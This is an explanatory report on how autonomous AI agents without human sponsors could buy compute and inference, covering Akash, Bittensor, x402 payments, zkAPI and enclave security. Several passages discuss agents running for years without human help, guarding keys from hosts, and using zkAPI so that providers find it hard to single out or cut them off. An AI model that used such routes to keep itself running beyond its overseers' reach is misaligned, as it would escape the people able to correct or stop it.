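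A lease fixes the hourly price but doesn't guarantee how long the lease will last. According to the text of an upgrade proposed for 11 June 2026, in Polkachu's *Prop 328* (2026), a provider that wanted its machine back could close a lease without warning. The upgrade would let a buyer require between one hour and 30 days' notice as a condition of the auction. During the notice period, the buyer would keep paying the full rate and the provider couldn't close the lease. An hour might be plenty for a batch job, but an agent has to find a new host and copy its memory and keys there. It has to do the same when it only wants a bigger machine, because a running lease can't change its processors, memory or storage.

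Akash is also recruiting suppliers whose machines may be less dependable than a data centre's. *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices* (Akash Network, 2026) announced early access on 25 February 2026 to Homenode, a programme for people with powerful GPUs at home. Javed's quarterly report argues that spreading machines across many homes makes the network resilient, since GPUs in Seoul and Frankfurt keep working if somebody attacks a data centre in the Middle East. That is true of the network as a whole, but a program on one machine still stops when that machine does. Akash designed Homenode for inference, where it can send the next request to a different home, so an agent is more likely to use these GPUs for inference than to run its own program on them.

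### The move to Solana and the forward market

Akash runs its own blockchain and pays about 100 validators to maintain it. Its owners want to move to Solana, a larger blockchain that many other applications share. Akash estimates that its entire marketplace would pay 0.075 SOL a day in fees there, or about $7 at the price Daodu gives for SOL, Solana's token.

AKT holders approved the first part of the move in a vote that ended on 2 November 2026, with 97.3% in favour and a turnout of 69.4%. According to Daodu, the vote authorised a version of AKT on Solana and a portal where holders can exchange their old AKT one for one over two years. Basis Desk's *Akash Network Approves 24-Month Migration to Solana* (2026) summarises the announcement as a two-year migration of the whole network, including the marketplace, but moving the marketplace needs a separate proposal, which had no date. Before that,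 Akash plans a trial of at least six weeks with 25 or more providers, followed by a 14-day rehearsal.

Holders must make the exchange themselves, and they can't reverse it. An agent with savings in AKT would have to notice the change and exchange its tokens before the portal closes. It would probably also need new code to rent machines once the marketplace has moved. An agent meant to run for years without human help has to handle changes like this as well as cover its daily costs.

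Akash's forward market could eventually make those costs more predictable. A forward contract fixes the terms of a future purchase now. Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026), a press release of 17 November, announced contracts under which buyers would receive actual GPU capacity on a future date. Akash's website still lists the product as "Coming soon". If it opens, an agent could protect itself against rising compute prices, but it would have to commit to buying capacity before knowing whether it will have enough customers to pay for it.

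## How Bittensor pays for model outputs

Bittensor pays miners for doing well in competitions. Each subnet runs its own competition, for instance to answer prompts quickly or write good code, and pays participants in newly created crypto tokens, known as emissions. A miner can therefore earn tokens without having a customer, unlike an Akash provider, which earns money when a customer rents its machine.

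The network leaves selling the results to each subnet. According to Learn Bittensor's *Understanding Subnets*, the people who score the miners often take part because they run applications that use the miners' services. But they don't have to run such applications, and the formulas that set emissions don't include what customers pay.

### Who does what in a subnet

According to Bittensor's *The network*, participants do the work, such as running AI models, on their own machines, while the blockchain records who takes part, combines the scores and makes the payments.

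A subnet's owner chooses the task and the scoring rules. Miners do the task, and validators test and score them. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the crypto tokens locked up to back it. Delegators can add their own tokens to the stake of a validator they trust and receive a share of its income after it takes a commission.

Each subnet has its own token, which people can exchange for TAO, the network's main token. The blockchain adds a block every 12 seconds, and each block currently creates one subnet token for each subnet's participants to share, or 7,200 a day per subnet. By default, 41% go to miners, 41% to validators and their delegators, and 18% to the subnet's owner. Under the rules in Bittensor's *Emissions*, the owner can change this split, as long as miners get at least 33% and validators at most 50%.

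### From scores to pay

A validator might secretly own a miner and overrate it. This is hard to prove, because two honest validators can disagree about how good a piece of writing is. Bittensor addresses this with a procedure called Yuma Consensus, which pays miners according to what validators holding most of the stake agree on.

Each validator submits a list of scores, one for each miner, and the blockchain scales the list so that it adds up to 1. A validator therefore can't raise one miner without lowering another. For each miner, the blockchain then finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, meaning that they gave the miner that score or a higher one. This is the stake-weighted median. The blockchain cuts any higher score down to the median but leaves lower scores alone. Finally, it multiplies each validator's remaining score by the validator's stake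 and adds up the results. In the notation of Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, slightly simplified, miner j's total is

R_j = Σ S_i × min(W_ij, M_j)

where S_i is validator i's share of the stake, W_ij is the score it gave the miner, and M_j is the median. Each miner's pay is proportional to its total.

Suppose validators A, B and C hold 45%, 30% and 25% of the stake. An honest validator would give miner X 0.8 and miner Y 0.2, but C secretly owns Y and gives it the full score.

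| | Stake | C cheats alone (X / Y) | B joins C (X / Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's scores | 45% | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| B's scores | 30% | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 / 1 |
| C's scores | 25% | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Stake-weighted median | | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 / 1 |
| Share of miners' pay | | 75% / 25% | 0% / 100% |

When C cheats alone, only 25% of the stake supports a score of 1 for Y, so the blockchain cuts that score to 0.2. Y then gets 25% of the miners' pay, compared with 40% without the cut and 20% if C had been honest. C still gains a little for its miner because the blockchain doesn't raise the zero that C gave X.

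C loses much more of its own income. Validators earn from each miner's success in proportion to how strongly they backed that miner, after the blockchain has cut excessive scores. If C keeps cheating, its share of the validators' pay eventually falls from 25% to 6.25%. If the miners share 100 subnet tokens and the validators share another 100, C and Y together receive 45 tokens when C is honest and 31.25 when it cheats.

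The same fraud succeeds if B helps, because 55% of the stake then supports a score of 1 for Y, and only 45% supports any score above zero for X. The blockchain cuts A's honest score for X to zero, and Y takes all the miners' pay. A gets only about 14% of the validators' pay, although it holds 45% of the stake. Bittensor states that the procedure assumes an honest majority of stake, so its security depends on how few holders could form a majority.

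An honest majority has more trouble keeping its share of the stake when quality is subjective. Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants to find when honest participants who started with 60% of the stake would keep that share against a group of cheats. If validators on the same side agreed exactly, the honest miners had to deserve at least 60% of the total score. If those validators' scores typically varied by 40% of the average, the honest miners had to deserve 73%, because dishonest scores were harder to tell from honest disagreement.

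Lui and Sun (2025) conclude in *Bittensor Protocol* that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. They work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI project. In records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025, they found that a miner's pay had a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.3 with its performance, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 with its own stake.

These correlations don't establish that. Lui and Sun measured performance by trust, the fraction of a miner's score that remains after the cut to the median. A bad miner that every validator rates equally low has perfect trust. The formula for a miner's pay also doesn't include the miner's own stake. Since miners are paid in stake, successful miners would accumulate it even if it had no effect on their earnings.

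### How subnets compete for new TAO

The blockchain also creates TAO, up to a limit of 21 million. In December 2025, a "halving" cut the amount from 1 TAO per block to 0.5, or 3,600 TAO a day, which the blockchain divides among the subnets. Each subnet's share goes into the pool where people exchange TAO for the subnet's own token, or is used to buy some of those tokens, rather than going directly to miners. The halving therefore left miners with as many subnet tokens as before but halved the flow of new TAO that supports the tokens' price.

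Bittensor has repeatedly changed how it divides the TAO:

| Period | What determines a subnet's share |
|---|---|
| Until 13 February 2025 | Votes by the 64 largest validators |
| February to November 2025 | Price of the subnet token |
| November 2025 to 23 June 2026 | TAO flowing into the subnet, minus TAO flowing out |
| From 23 June 2026 | Smoothed price, reduced if the subnet withholds miners' pay |
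| From 27 July 2026 | As before, with an extra reduction for subnets with small shares |

The original price rule was easy to exploit. TAO Daily's *dTAO Demystified* explains that a team could push up the price of its own subnet token, collect emissions while the price was high and deliver nothing useful. The inflow rule that replaced it gave a subnet no TAO if investors withdrew at least as much as they put in, according to TAO Daily's *Why NetTaoFlow Could Reshape Subnet Competition*. Bittensor returned to a price rule in June 2026, according to Taostats' *How emission is determined*. The new rule uses an average price that moves very slowly for new subnets, so a brief surge at launch gains them little.

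Bittensor penalizes subnets whose validators direct miners' rewards to the subnet owner's address, where the blockchain destroys or recycles them. A subnet that withholds half its miners' rewards this way now competes as if its price were half as high.

The July change favours large subnets. By default, the subnet with the 32nd-largest share keeps 50% of it, a subnet with twice that share keeps 89%, and one with half that share keeps 11%. The blockchain then rescales all the shares to add up to 100%. The smallest of these three subnets therefore gets a ninth as much TAO as the 32nd, whereas it would have got half as much under the June rule.

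All these rules depend on the judgment of large validators or investors. Paying customers might make a subnet token more attractive, but investors can also buy it because they expect other investors to.

### One trade, and the return to small subnets

Suppose a subnet's pool holds 1,000 TAO and 100,000 subnet tokens, so one subnet token costs 0.01 TAO. In a constant-product pool, a trade leaves the product of the two amounts unchanged, apart from fees, so here it stays at 100 million. If somebody adds 100 TAO, the pool then holds 1,100 TAO and 90,909 subnet tokens, and the buyer receives the other 9,091. The price rises 21%, to 1,100/90,909, or 0.0121 TAO.

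In general, a purchase worth a fraction x of the pool's TAO raises the price by

(1 + x)² − 1

The same 100 TAO would raise the price by only 2% in a pool ten times as large. In *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, Maymin (2026) uses this arithmetic to predict that emissions give small subnets higher returns and that halving emissions should halve this advantage. Maymin discloses a financial interest as co-owner of Djinn, a project on Bittensor.

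To test the prediction, Maymin took daily data on 128 subnets from February 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them each day by the total value of their tokens. Measured in TAO, the smallest third gained an average of 0.87% a day while the largest third lost 0.14%, a gap of 1.01 percentage points. The gap averaged 1.17 points before the December 2025 halving and 0.51 afterwards, which is 44% of its earlier level and close to the predicted 50%.

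The statistical evidence for the halving's effect is weaker than this match suggests. Over the whole period, the fall from 1.17 to 0.51 has a p-value (the probability of a change at least that large if the halving had no effect) of 0.156, which is not significant by the usual standard. Maymin's abstract pairs the same fall with a p-value of 0.044, but that figure comes from comparing the 60 days before and after the halving, when the gap fell by much more than half, from 1.11 to 0.24 points. Maymin also acknowledges that the inflow rule changed at nearly the same time, so the data can't fully separate the two effects.

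The proposed mechanism has another problem, at least under the current rules. Maymin's calculation treats new TAO as a purchase of subnet tokens, but only TAO above a certain cap buys them and raises the price. Bittensor adds the rest to a pool together with subnet tokens, in proportions that leave the price unchanged. In Taostats' example, 79% of the TAO for one established subnet went to purchases. The cap is higher for young subnets, which tend to be small, so a smaller share of their TAO should raise the price.

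Trading costs would have made the gap hard to exploit anyway. Maymin estimates that they would have cut the daily return on a $10,000 portfolio from 1.01% to 0.36%, and that a $100,000 portfolio would have lost about 5.5% a day. These estimates assume the worst case, in which the investor replaces the whole portfolio daily. On the same assumption, the gap after the halving wouldn't have covered even the $10,000 portfolio's costs. An agent with $1,000 would have paid much less to trade, but 0.5% of $1,000 is only $5 a day before costs.

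### An agent as a customer

An agent that wants answers from a Bittensor subnet usually has to buy them from an intermediary. Bittensor's *Mining* says miners have no reason to serve anyone except validators, since only validators can score them. The intermediary is therefore a validator or a company that works with one, and it sets its own prices, payment methods and terms. TAO Daily's *The Subnets With Actual Paying Customers (Yes, They Exist)* describes such subnets as independent businesses on top of a shared reward system. One of them, Targon, runs a full cloud service.

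Emissions can let a seller charge less than the work costs. The seller may be unable to keep that discount if the subnet token's price falls, which a change in Bittensor's emission rules could cause.

The scoring rules also determine what the customer gets. TAO Daily's *The Subnet That Runs Itself* describes the rules for Constantinople, an inference subnet that an AI agent reportedly operates. About 40% of a miner's score depends on how many text tokens it produces per second, 20% on how quickly its answers begin, and 40% on passing checks that it ran the right model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Miners therefore compete to run a small open-weight model from 2024 quickly and gain nothing by offering a more capable one. The subnet might suit an agent sorting thousands of emails, but it would be a poor choice for difficult jobs.

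The network can also remove a subnet. In Maymin's 406 days of data, it removed the projects in 21 of the 128 subnet places, and other projects took those places. An agent that depended on one of the removed subnets would have needed another supplier.

### An agent as a miner

Mining seems like a natural source of income for an agent because the network itself pays miners, so the agent doesn't have to find customers. To join a subnet, a miner needs a wallet and a registration payment. According to Bittensor's *For agents*, the network's software is designed for agents to operate, with limits on what they may spend. However, an agent with a spending cap can't register until somebody raises the cap, because the registration price can change until the moment of purchase.

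At the default settings, the registration price halves about every 72 minutes and rises by 26% whenever someone joins. It stays level if about three miners join every 72 minutes, or 60 a day. A subnet normally has 256 places for miners and validators together, and once it is full, each arrival pushes out the participant that earns least. Newcomers have some protection for about 13.7 hours by default, though many subnets allow longer. The registration payment is not refundable, but Bittensor's *Registration collateral* explains that a subnet can turn part of it into a deposit that the miner recovers only by earning rewards. This feature is off by default, according to Taostats' *Miner collateral*.

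By a rough estimate, an average miner could make a profit. The miners on one subnet together earn 2,952 subnet tokens a day, which is about $10,200 if a subnet token is worth 0.01 TAO and TAO costs $345, its price in March 2026. Renting an RTX 4090 on Akash costs $8.64 a day, so the agent would need less than 0.1% of that pay to cover it. If 200 miners shared the pay equally, each would get about $51 a day.

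But miners don't share the pay equally. Ridges, a subnet for coding agents, gives its whole reward to the winner. TAO Daily's *Analytics for the Top Daily Earning Subnets and Miners in Bittensor* reports that this winner earned 107.65 TAO in one day, while many miners on other subnets earned little or nothing. On the Constantinople subnet, the minimum usable card is the RTX 4090, which produces about 60 text tokens a second, compared with more than 200 for the top miners' data-centre GPUs. An agent with a cheap rented GPU would start near the bottom, where eviction is most likely. If mining on Constantinople became easily profitable, more miners would join and drive up the registration price.

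An agent might do better in a contest for the best code, where ideas matter more than hardware. But its rivals can use the same models, and in a winner-takes-all contest it may have to pay for many losing attempts before it earns anything.

Validators' backing of a miner builds up over time, but in Bittensor's published formulas this build-up affects only what validators earn. Bittensor's mining guide claims, contrary to the formulas, that it makes an established miner earn more than an identical newcomer. A newcomer does have to pay for its machine while it waits for validators to find it and begin scoring it.

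The miner's pay is also less secure than its dollar value suggests. In a 2026 snapshot on Bittensor's website, the smoothed prices of all subnet tokens added up to 1.30 TAO. At those prices, participants received subnet tokens worth up to 1.30 TAO with each block, while the network created only 0.5 TAO. If most participants sold and nobody else bought, prices would fall. FlowSniper Research's *The Yield Illusion*, an audit by a trading firm, found that the median subnet token lost 10.1% over 90 days ending in June 2026, not counting subnets that the network removed during that period. An agent can limit this risk by selling its subnet tokens as soon as they arrive.

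The agent also has to protect its money. Bittensor advises miners to keep the private key that controls their funds off the mining machine, because mining software includes a lot of code from strangers. An agent that follows this advice needs a second machine, though a cheap one would do.

Published accounts of agents that mine give little evidence of profit. TAO Daily's *How to Mine a Bittensor Subnet with an AI Agent* describes an agent that chooses subnets, installs the software and learns from failed entries. A person supplies the starting money and should oversee passwords and expensive purchases. The article reports no earnings. In TAO Daily's *How to Build Self-Running AI Agents on Bittensor*, a Bittensor developer known as Const says that a group of six agents, including a TAO miner, pays for itself. The article attributes the income to the agents that trade on a crypto exchange and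 gives no figure for the miner's earnings.

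## What a buyer with only a crypto wallet can purchase

Akash, Render and Bittensor all settle payments in crypto tokens, but a wallet alone isn't always enough to buy from them. The requirements depend on who takes the order, and several ordinary companies now ask less of customers than some sellers on these networks do.

### Buying from the decentralized networks

A buyer who deals directly with Akash's blockchain needs only a wallet with the right crypto tokens. Posting a request and accepting a bid don't require an email address, a card or an identity check. A provider can turn a customer down by not bidding, but it can't stop other providers from bidding. An agent that earns USDC must first exchange some of it for AKT to get the ACT that new workloads require.

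Akash also has a website, Akash Console, where customers can rent the same machines and pay by card. A program that rents through Console uses an API key, a secret code it sends with each request to identify the customer. AkashML, which sells inference from open-weight models on the network's machines, also uses API keys. Javed describes a service called Akash Agents that sets up a ready-made agent on Akash in a few minutes, once the user enters a key from Console and another from AkashML. The agent runs on decentralized machines, but it stops working if the issuer of either key cancels that key.

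AkashML also sells through OpenRouter, a company that identifies customers by API key and passes their prompts to many inference suppliers. AkashML processed 1.7 billion text tokens a day there in early 2026, according to Javed. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) puts OpenRouter's total in November at roughly 25 trillion a day, so AkashML's earlier volume would be less than 0.01% of it. A reseller like OpenRouter can cut off suppliers as well as customers. Miller reports that OpenRouter disconnected three suppliers after a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them.

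Buyers of inference from Bittensor also go through an intermediary. Chutes, for example, sells inference from one of the subnets, and its customers accept its terms.

### How x402 replaces the API key

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate, has included a "Payment Required" code, 402, since 1997. It went unused for decades because card fees were too high for small payments, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). Coinbase revived the code in May 2025 with x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a single web request. The Linux Foundation, which looks after many open software projects, now oversees x402, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

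Cloudflare's *x402* describes a purchase in five steps:

1. The buyer's program asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the crypto token and blockchain it accepts, and the address to pay.
3. The program signs an authorization for the payment and repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. The server checks the signature and settles the payment on the blockchain, either by itself or through a company called a facilitator.
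5. The server sends the forecast.

The whole exchange can take less than a second. In an example from Solana AI's *Open Infrastructure for Intelligence*, a forecast costs 0.002 USDC and the payment takes 0.4 seconds. The seller never receives the buyer's private key, and the facilitator pays the blockchain's transaction fee.

The buyer pays before it sees the result, and x402 doesn't confirm delivery, as EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) points out. An agent that loses a fifth of a cent to a bad seller can switch to another seller, but it risks much more if it buys a month of server time in one payment.

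A fixed price per request also suits a weather forecast, which is always about the same size, better than it suits inference, where the seller can't know in advance how many text tokens an answer will take. An inference seller that charges a fixed price must either limit the length of its answers or charge everyone enough to cover the long ones. Coinbase documents an alternative in which the buyer authorizes a maximum and the seller charges only for what the buyer used, but few sellers have adopted it. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the option on 259 of about 25,000 listings in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services, and the addresses behind those 259 listings had earned at most $1,041 in total.

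Inference is nevertheless the largest category of x402 purchases, according to FintecDaily's summary of a report by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. FintecDaily gives possible prices of $0.02 for a question and $0.08 for generating some code. The agent in the earlier example, which spends $0.50 on inference for each attempt at a job, could ask 25 questions per attempt at $0.02 each.

### How much of the volume is artificial

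*Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, by the end of September 2026. FintecDaily puts the total across all blockchains at more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million, an average of about $0.30 each.

These totals are a poor guide to how much people and agents buy. A company can pay itself through x402 millions of times at almost no cost, because the facilitator covers the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators spent about $356,000 on fees for 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, or roughly a quarter of a cent per payment.

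To find artificial payments, they traced where the money came from and where it went afterwards. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds, or whose addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be chance, and then sorted the payments into three classes:

| Class | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% |
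| Internal: payer and seller belonged to the same linked group, but some money left it | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the money went outside any group that the payer was known to belong to | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% |

Three wallets made nearly all of the self-payments, about 27 million, and all three stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. In the largest internal group, which Ling and colleagues link to a service called lnpay, a funder put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which later returned 98% of the money to the funder.

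An internal payment may be real, because a company that holds its customers' money might record purchases by moving it between its own wallets. The blockchain wouldn't show the difference. Ling and colleagues therefore give a wide range for independent trade over the 280 days. The upper limit, $20.3 million, includes every payment they couldn't prove fictitious. The lower limit, $187,861 or about $670 a day, includes only payments that demonstrably reached a seller in Coinbase's catalogue from outside the seller's own group, so it omits any real business that never joined the catalogue.

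*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a separate analysis from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, also discards about half the value. It starts with $52.7 million on three blockchains and removes wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which leaves $25.6 million. The similar result is weak confirmation because the two methods remove different things, and Hodge's last filter would also exclude honest sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

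Hodge then estimates that agents account for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. The rest could come from ordinary scripts, which leave the same record on the blockchain. Both estimates include only buyers whose payments vary in size, on the theory that agents try different products. An agent that buys the same answer service at the same price all day would count as a script, so the true share could be higher.

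Monthly estimates are also small. Hodge puts agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Bitquery counted $2.6 billion in x402-style payments for August 2026, but almost nine tenths of that went through one contract that moves funds between blockchains. Agents on Base and Polygon spent only about $57,000. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) traced $32,900 to listed sellers on Base over 30 days, an average of about $22 for each of the 1,521 sellers in its data.

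None of these counts is exact, because x402 payments aren't labeled as such on the blockchain. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) found 91.5 million transactions on Base and 28.2 million on Solana by using facilitators' known addresses, and warns that this method can include tests and unrelated transfers. But every attempt to isolate real customers has found a small market.

The range of things for sale is also narrower than the number of listings suggests. Ling and colleagues found that the 25,163 listings for Base led to only 811 distinct payment addresses, and that two mass producers accounted for 77% of the listings. When they contacted the 910 web hosts behind the listings, only 474 replied with a valid request for payment. Of the 811 addresses, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had earned less than $4 each. The agent in the earlier example had fixed costs of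 $5 a day, so the typical seller's total revenue wouldn't have covered one day.

### What pay.sh and zkAPI hide

Solana AI offers pay.sh, a tool that lets an agent with a Solana wallet buy from hundreds of services, paying for each call in USDC without an account or API key. The seller receives a wallet address instead of a name, but the buyer's privacy is limited because Solana's ledger is public and anyone who knows the address can see the wallet's transactions. The source of a wallet's money can also help identify its owner. On Base, Ling and colleagues traced the first funds of the three self-paying wallets to the crypto exchanges Binance and Gate, and large exchanges normally check their customers' identities.

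Ethereum's zkAPI gives the buyer more privacy. The Ethereum Foundation launched it on 1 October 2026 with the Open Anonymity Project, which develops privacy software for AI (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models*). The buyer deposits USDC, ether or another crypto token in a vault on Ethereum. The buyer's software then produces a zero-knowledge proof that some deposit in the vault covers the request, without revealing which one. A server checks the proof and issues a temporary API key with a spending cap. The buyer uses that key to send prompts directly to the model provider. When the key expires, the server deducts the cost from the buyer's private balance.

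Neither the server nor the model provider can tell which depositor is behind a request. But the deposit is public and the provider can read the prompts, so an agent that begins every prompt with its name and the same long instructions would identify itself. The provider can presumably also tell which requests used the same temporary key. The February 2026 design behind zkAPI, by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation's Davide Crapis, was meant to make a user's requests unlinkable. In an example from *ZK API Usage Credits*, a user deposits 100 USDC and makes 500 queries, and the provider can't link any of them to each other.

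zkAPI might mainly help an agent without a sponsor by making it hard for a model provider to single out that agent and refuse its money. The provider could still reject prompts it objected to, and the server could stop issuing keys altogether.

### Ordinary companies that accept wallets

An agent can buy data and answers through x402, but its own code still needs a server. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) reports that Conway Cloud sells Linux servers and inference for stablecoin, with no account, identity check or human registration. Conway built it for agents that must pay for their own computing, such as its Automaton. As of February 2026, nobody had verified that the service worked at a meaningful scale.

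Conway Cloud requires as little identification as Akash's blockchain does, but its customers depend on Conway. If Conway closed or changed its rules, they couldn't simply accept another provider's bid, as they could on Akash. Any closed models it offers also depend on their developers.

The data company Dune has also started selling to agents that have no Dune account, at $0.05 per credit. It uses the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which comes from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo and competes with x402. MPP launched in March 2026 with more than 100 services in its directory. Early use was light, with about $25,000 in payments over the first few weeks, according to Visa.

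Since 18 August 2026, developers who build agents with AWS's Bedrock AgentCore service have been able to let those agents pay other sellers through x402 or MPP, EconoTimes reports. The developer sets a budget and an expiry time, and AWS checks each payment against the budget before signing it. An agent without a sponsor still can't rent a server from AWS, because AWS requires an account.

### Wallet payment without decentralized supply

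The following table compares what these sellers require with who provides the service.

| Route | What the buyer needs | Who provides the service | Who can refuse the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, directly on the blockchain | Wallet with ACT, plus a little AKT for fees | Independent machine owners | Each provider, for its own machines |
| Akash Console, used by a program | API key; the site accepts cards | Independent machine owners | Console's operator, or each provider |
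| AkashML | API key | Independent machine owners | AkashML |
| OpenRouter | API key | Many inference suppliers, including AkashML | OpenRouter |
| A typical x402 seller | Wallet with USDC | The seller | The seller |
| pay.sh | Solana wallet with USDC | Hundreds of separate services | Each service |
| zkAPI | Deposit of ether, USDC or another accepted token on Ethereum | The model's provider | The zkAPI server or the model's provider |
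| Conway Cloud | Wallet with stablecoin | Conway | Conway |
| Dune | Payment through MPP | Dune | Dune |

Only buying directly on Akash clearly lets a buyer pay by wallet and choose among independent machine owners. AkashML uses decentralized machines but requires a key, while Conway and Dune accept payment without an account but provide the service themselves. An agent that wants to pay by wallet therefore no longer needs to find a decentralized network. Most of the account-free options are recent. Coinbase launched x402 in 2025, and MPP, Cloudflare's temporary accounts and zkAPI followed in 2026.

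Centralized sellers might not be a problem for an agent that can switch between them. With x402, trying a new seller takes one request, and dozens of companies selling the same open-weight model could be almost as hard to shut off as a decentralized network. But the payment system these sellers share is much more concentrated. Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator handled 64% of x402 payments on Base, and Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 payment value on three blockchains was in USDC. A seller can change facilitators or settle payments itself. But if Circle froze an agent's USDC, the agent would lose access to nearly all of these sellers unless it held another crypto token it could exchange.

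## Trusting a stranger's machine with keys and answers

An agent that signs payments on a rented machine exposes its private key to the host, because programs normally keep their data unencrypted in memory while they run. A host that copies the key can empty the wallet, and on the blockchain the theft would look like any other payment by the agent.

### How a processor can vouch for a program

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to look inside. The processor encrypts the memory of a program running there with keys that it never gives to the operating system. Intel's version for whole virtual machines is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Recent Nvidia GPUs extend the protection to models that run on them.

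The agent can't reliably tell from the inside whether its enclave is real. A dishonest host could run the same program in ordinary memory and alter any test the program performs. Somebody outside has to check, through a procedure called remote attestation:

1. The host starts the agent's software in an enclave, and the processor computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes.
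2. The software generates its wallet keys inside the enclave.
3. An outsider sends a random number.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint, the random number and, if the software supplies it, the wallet's address. Certificates link the signing key to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The outsider checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the published code, and confirms that the random number is the right one, which rules out an old statement.

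It is reasonably safe for an outsider to send the agent money or secrets only after checking its attestation. The outsider could be a sponsor, a customer, or the agent's existing copy, which should check a new host before sending its key there. Attestation also guards against the developer. If the published code never exports the private key, the developer can't have kept a copy. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an agent, TEE_HEE, that used an enclave to show that it alone controlled its Twitter account and Ethereum key.

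### The Funding Agent

Secret Network, a blockchain project that rents out enclaves called SecretVMs, built the Funding Agent as a demonstration. *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself*, by Autonomys, the company that supplies the agent's storage, explains how it works. The agent generated its private key inside a SecretVM and holds USDC on Base. When its computing credits run low, it moves USDC from the wallet to its SecretVM balance without a person or outside program prompting it. The money comes from donations by people who chat with it, so the agent isn't self-funding.

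The agent saves every conversation to Autonomys' storage network, where a replacement machine can read the history and continue. Autonomys doesn't explain how the replacement would get the private key. If the key exists in only one enclave, losing that machine means losing the wallet. If the agent can copy the key to another enclave, the code that determines which machines qualify needs as much protection as the key.

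Renting the replacement machine should be the easy part. Secret Network's *SecretVM REST API for Agents (x402)* describes how an agent can add credit and create a new machine by signing requests with its wallet key.

### What Akash's release covers

Akash introduced confidential computing in July 2026. In *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash*, Osuri says a buyer adds one line to the usual request, and only providers that advertise suitable hardware can bid. The program then runs in its own small virtual machine, which has encrypted memory and can include a protected GPU.

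Asking for an enclave doesn't prove that the provider supplied one, as Osuri acknowledges. Akash's example, a private chatbot, performs no attestation. Under Akash Network's *Confidential Compute via Kata Containers*, each protected workload includes by default a helper program that collects the processor's signed statement, but the buyer has to check it. Akash was still developing tools to make this check a routine part of renting a machine. Until they exist, an agent must use its own checking code or take the provider's word.

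Supply was also limited at launch, and Osuri warned that buyers might receive no bids. On Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs, traffic between GPUs isn't encrypted, which matters for models too large for one GPU. Data enters a protected Hopper GPU at only about 4 gigabytes a second, but this is a minor nuisance because a 140-gigabyte model would load in about 35 seconds.

More seriously, Osuri claimed that the encrypted memory is inaccessible even to "anyone with physical access to the infrastructure", although researchers had shown otherwise nine months earlier.

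### Attacks on the hardware

Three attacks disclosed in 2025 defeated enclaves on machines the attacker could physically access. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which used equipment costing less than €50 and worked despite Intel's and AMD's fixes for an earlier attack. WireTap affected SGX, an older Intel technology. TEE.fail, by researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech, affected Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP and also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000.

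The attackers could forge attestations as well as read secrets. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses enclaves, describes two cases. The TEE.fail researchers forged an attestation that passed Intel's checks at the highest trust level. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and received the secret seed that its machines share. Autonomys' *Introducing Auto Secret Agent* says SecretVMs use TDX, so TEE.fail is the more relevant attack for the Funding Agent.

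Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist attackers with physical access. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a response to a report of one such attack, said the company planned no mitigations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to a shared weakness in how the processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can fix.

Other attacks don't require touching the machine. Fabricked, presented in 2026, lets a malicious host read and change memory protected by SEV-SNP and forge attestations using software alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Chip makers can often patch software flaws, but an agent depends on its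 host to install the patch.

The chip makers' position is more reasonable for a guarded data centre than for Akash. An Amazon employee would have to get past guards and colleagues to tamper with a server, while an Akash provider may own the machine and keep it at home. An attestation can't be used to tell these cases apart, because it identifies the chip and the software but not the machine's location.

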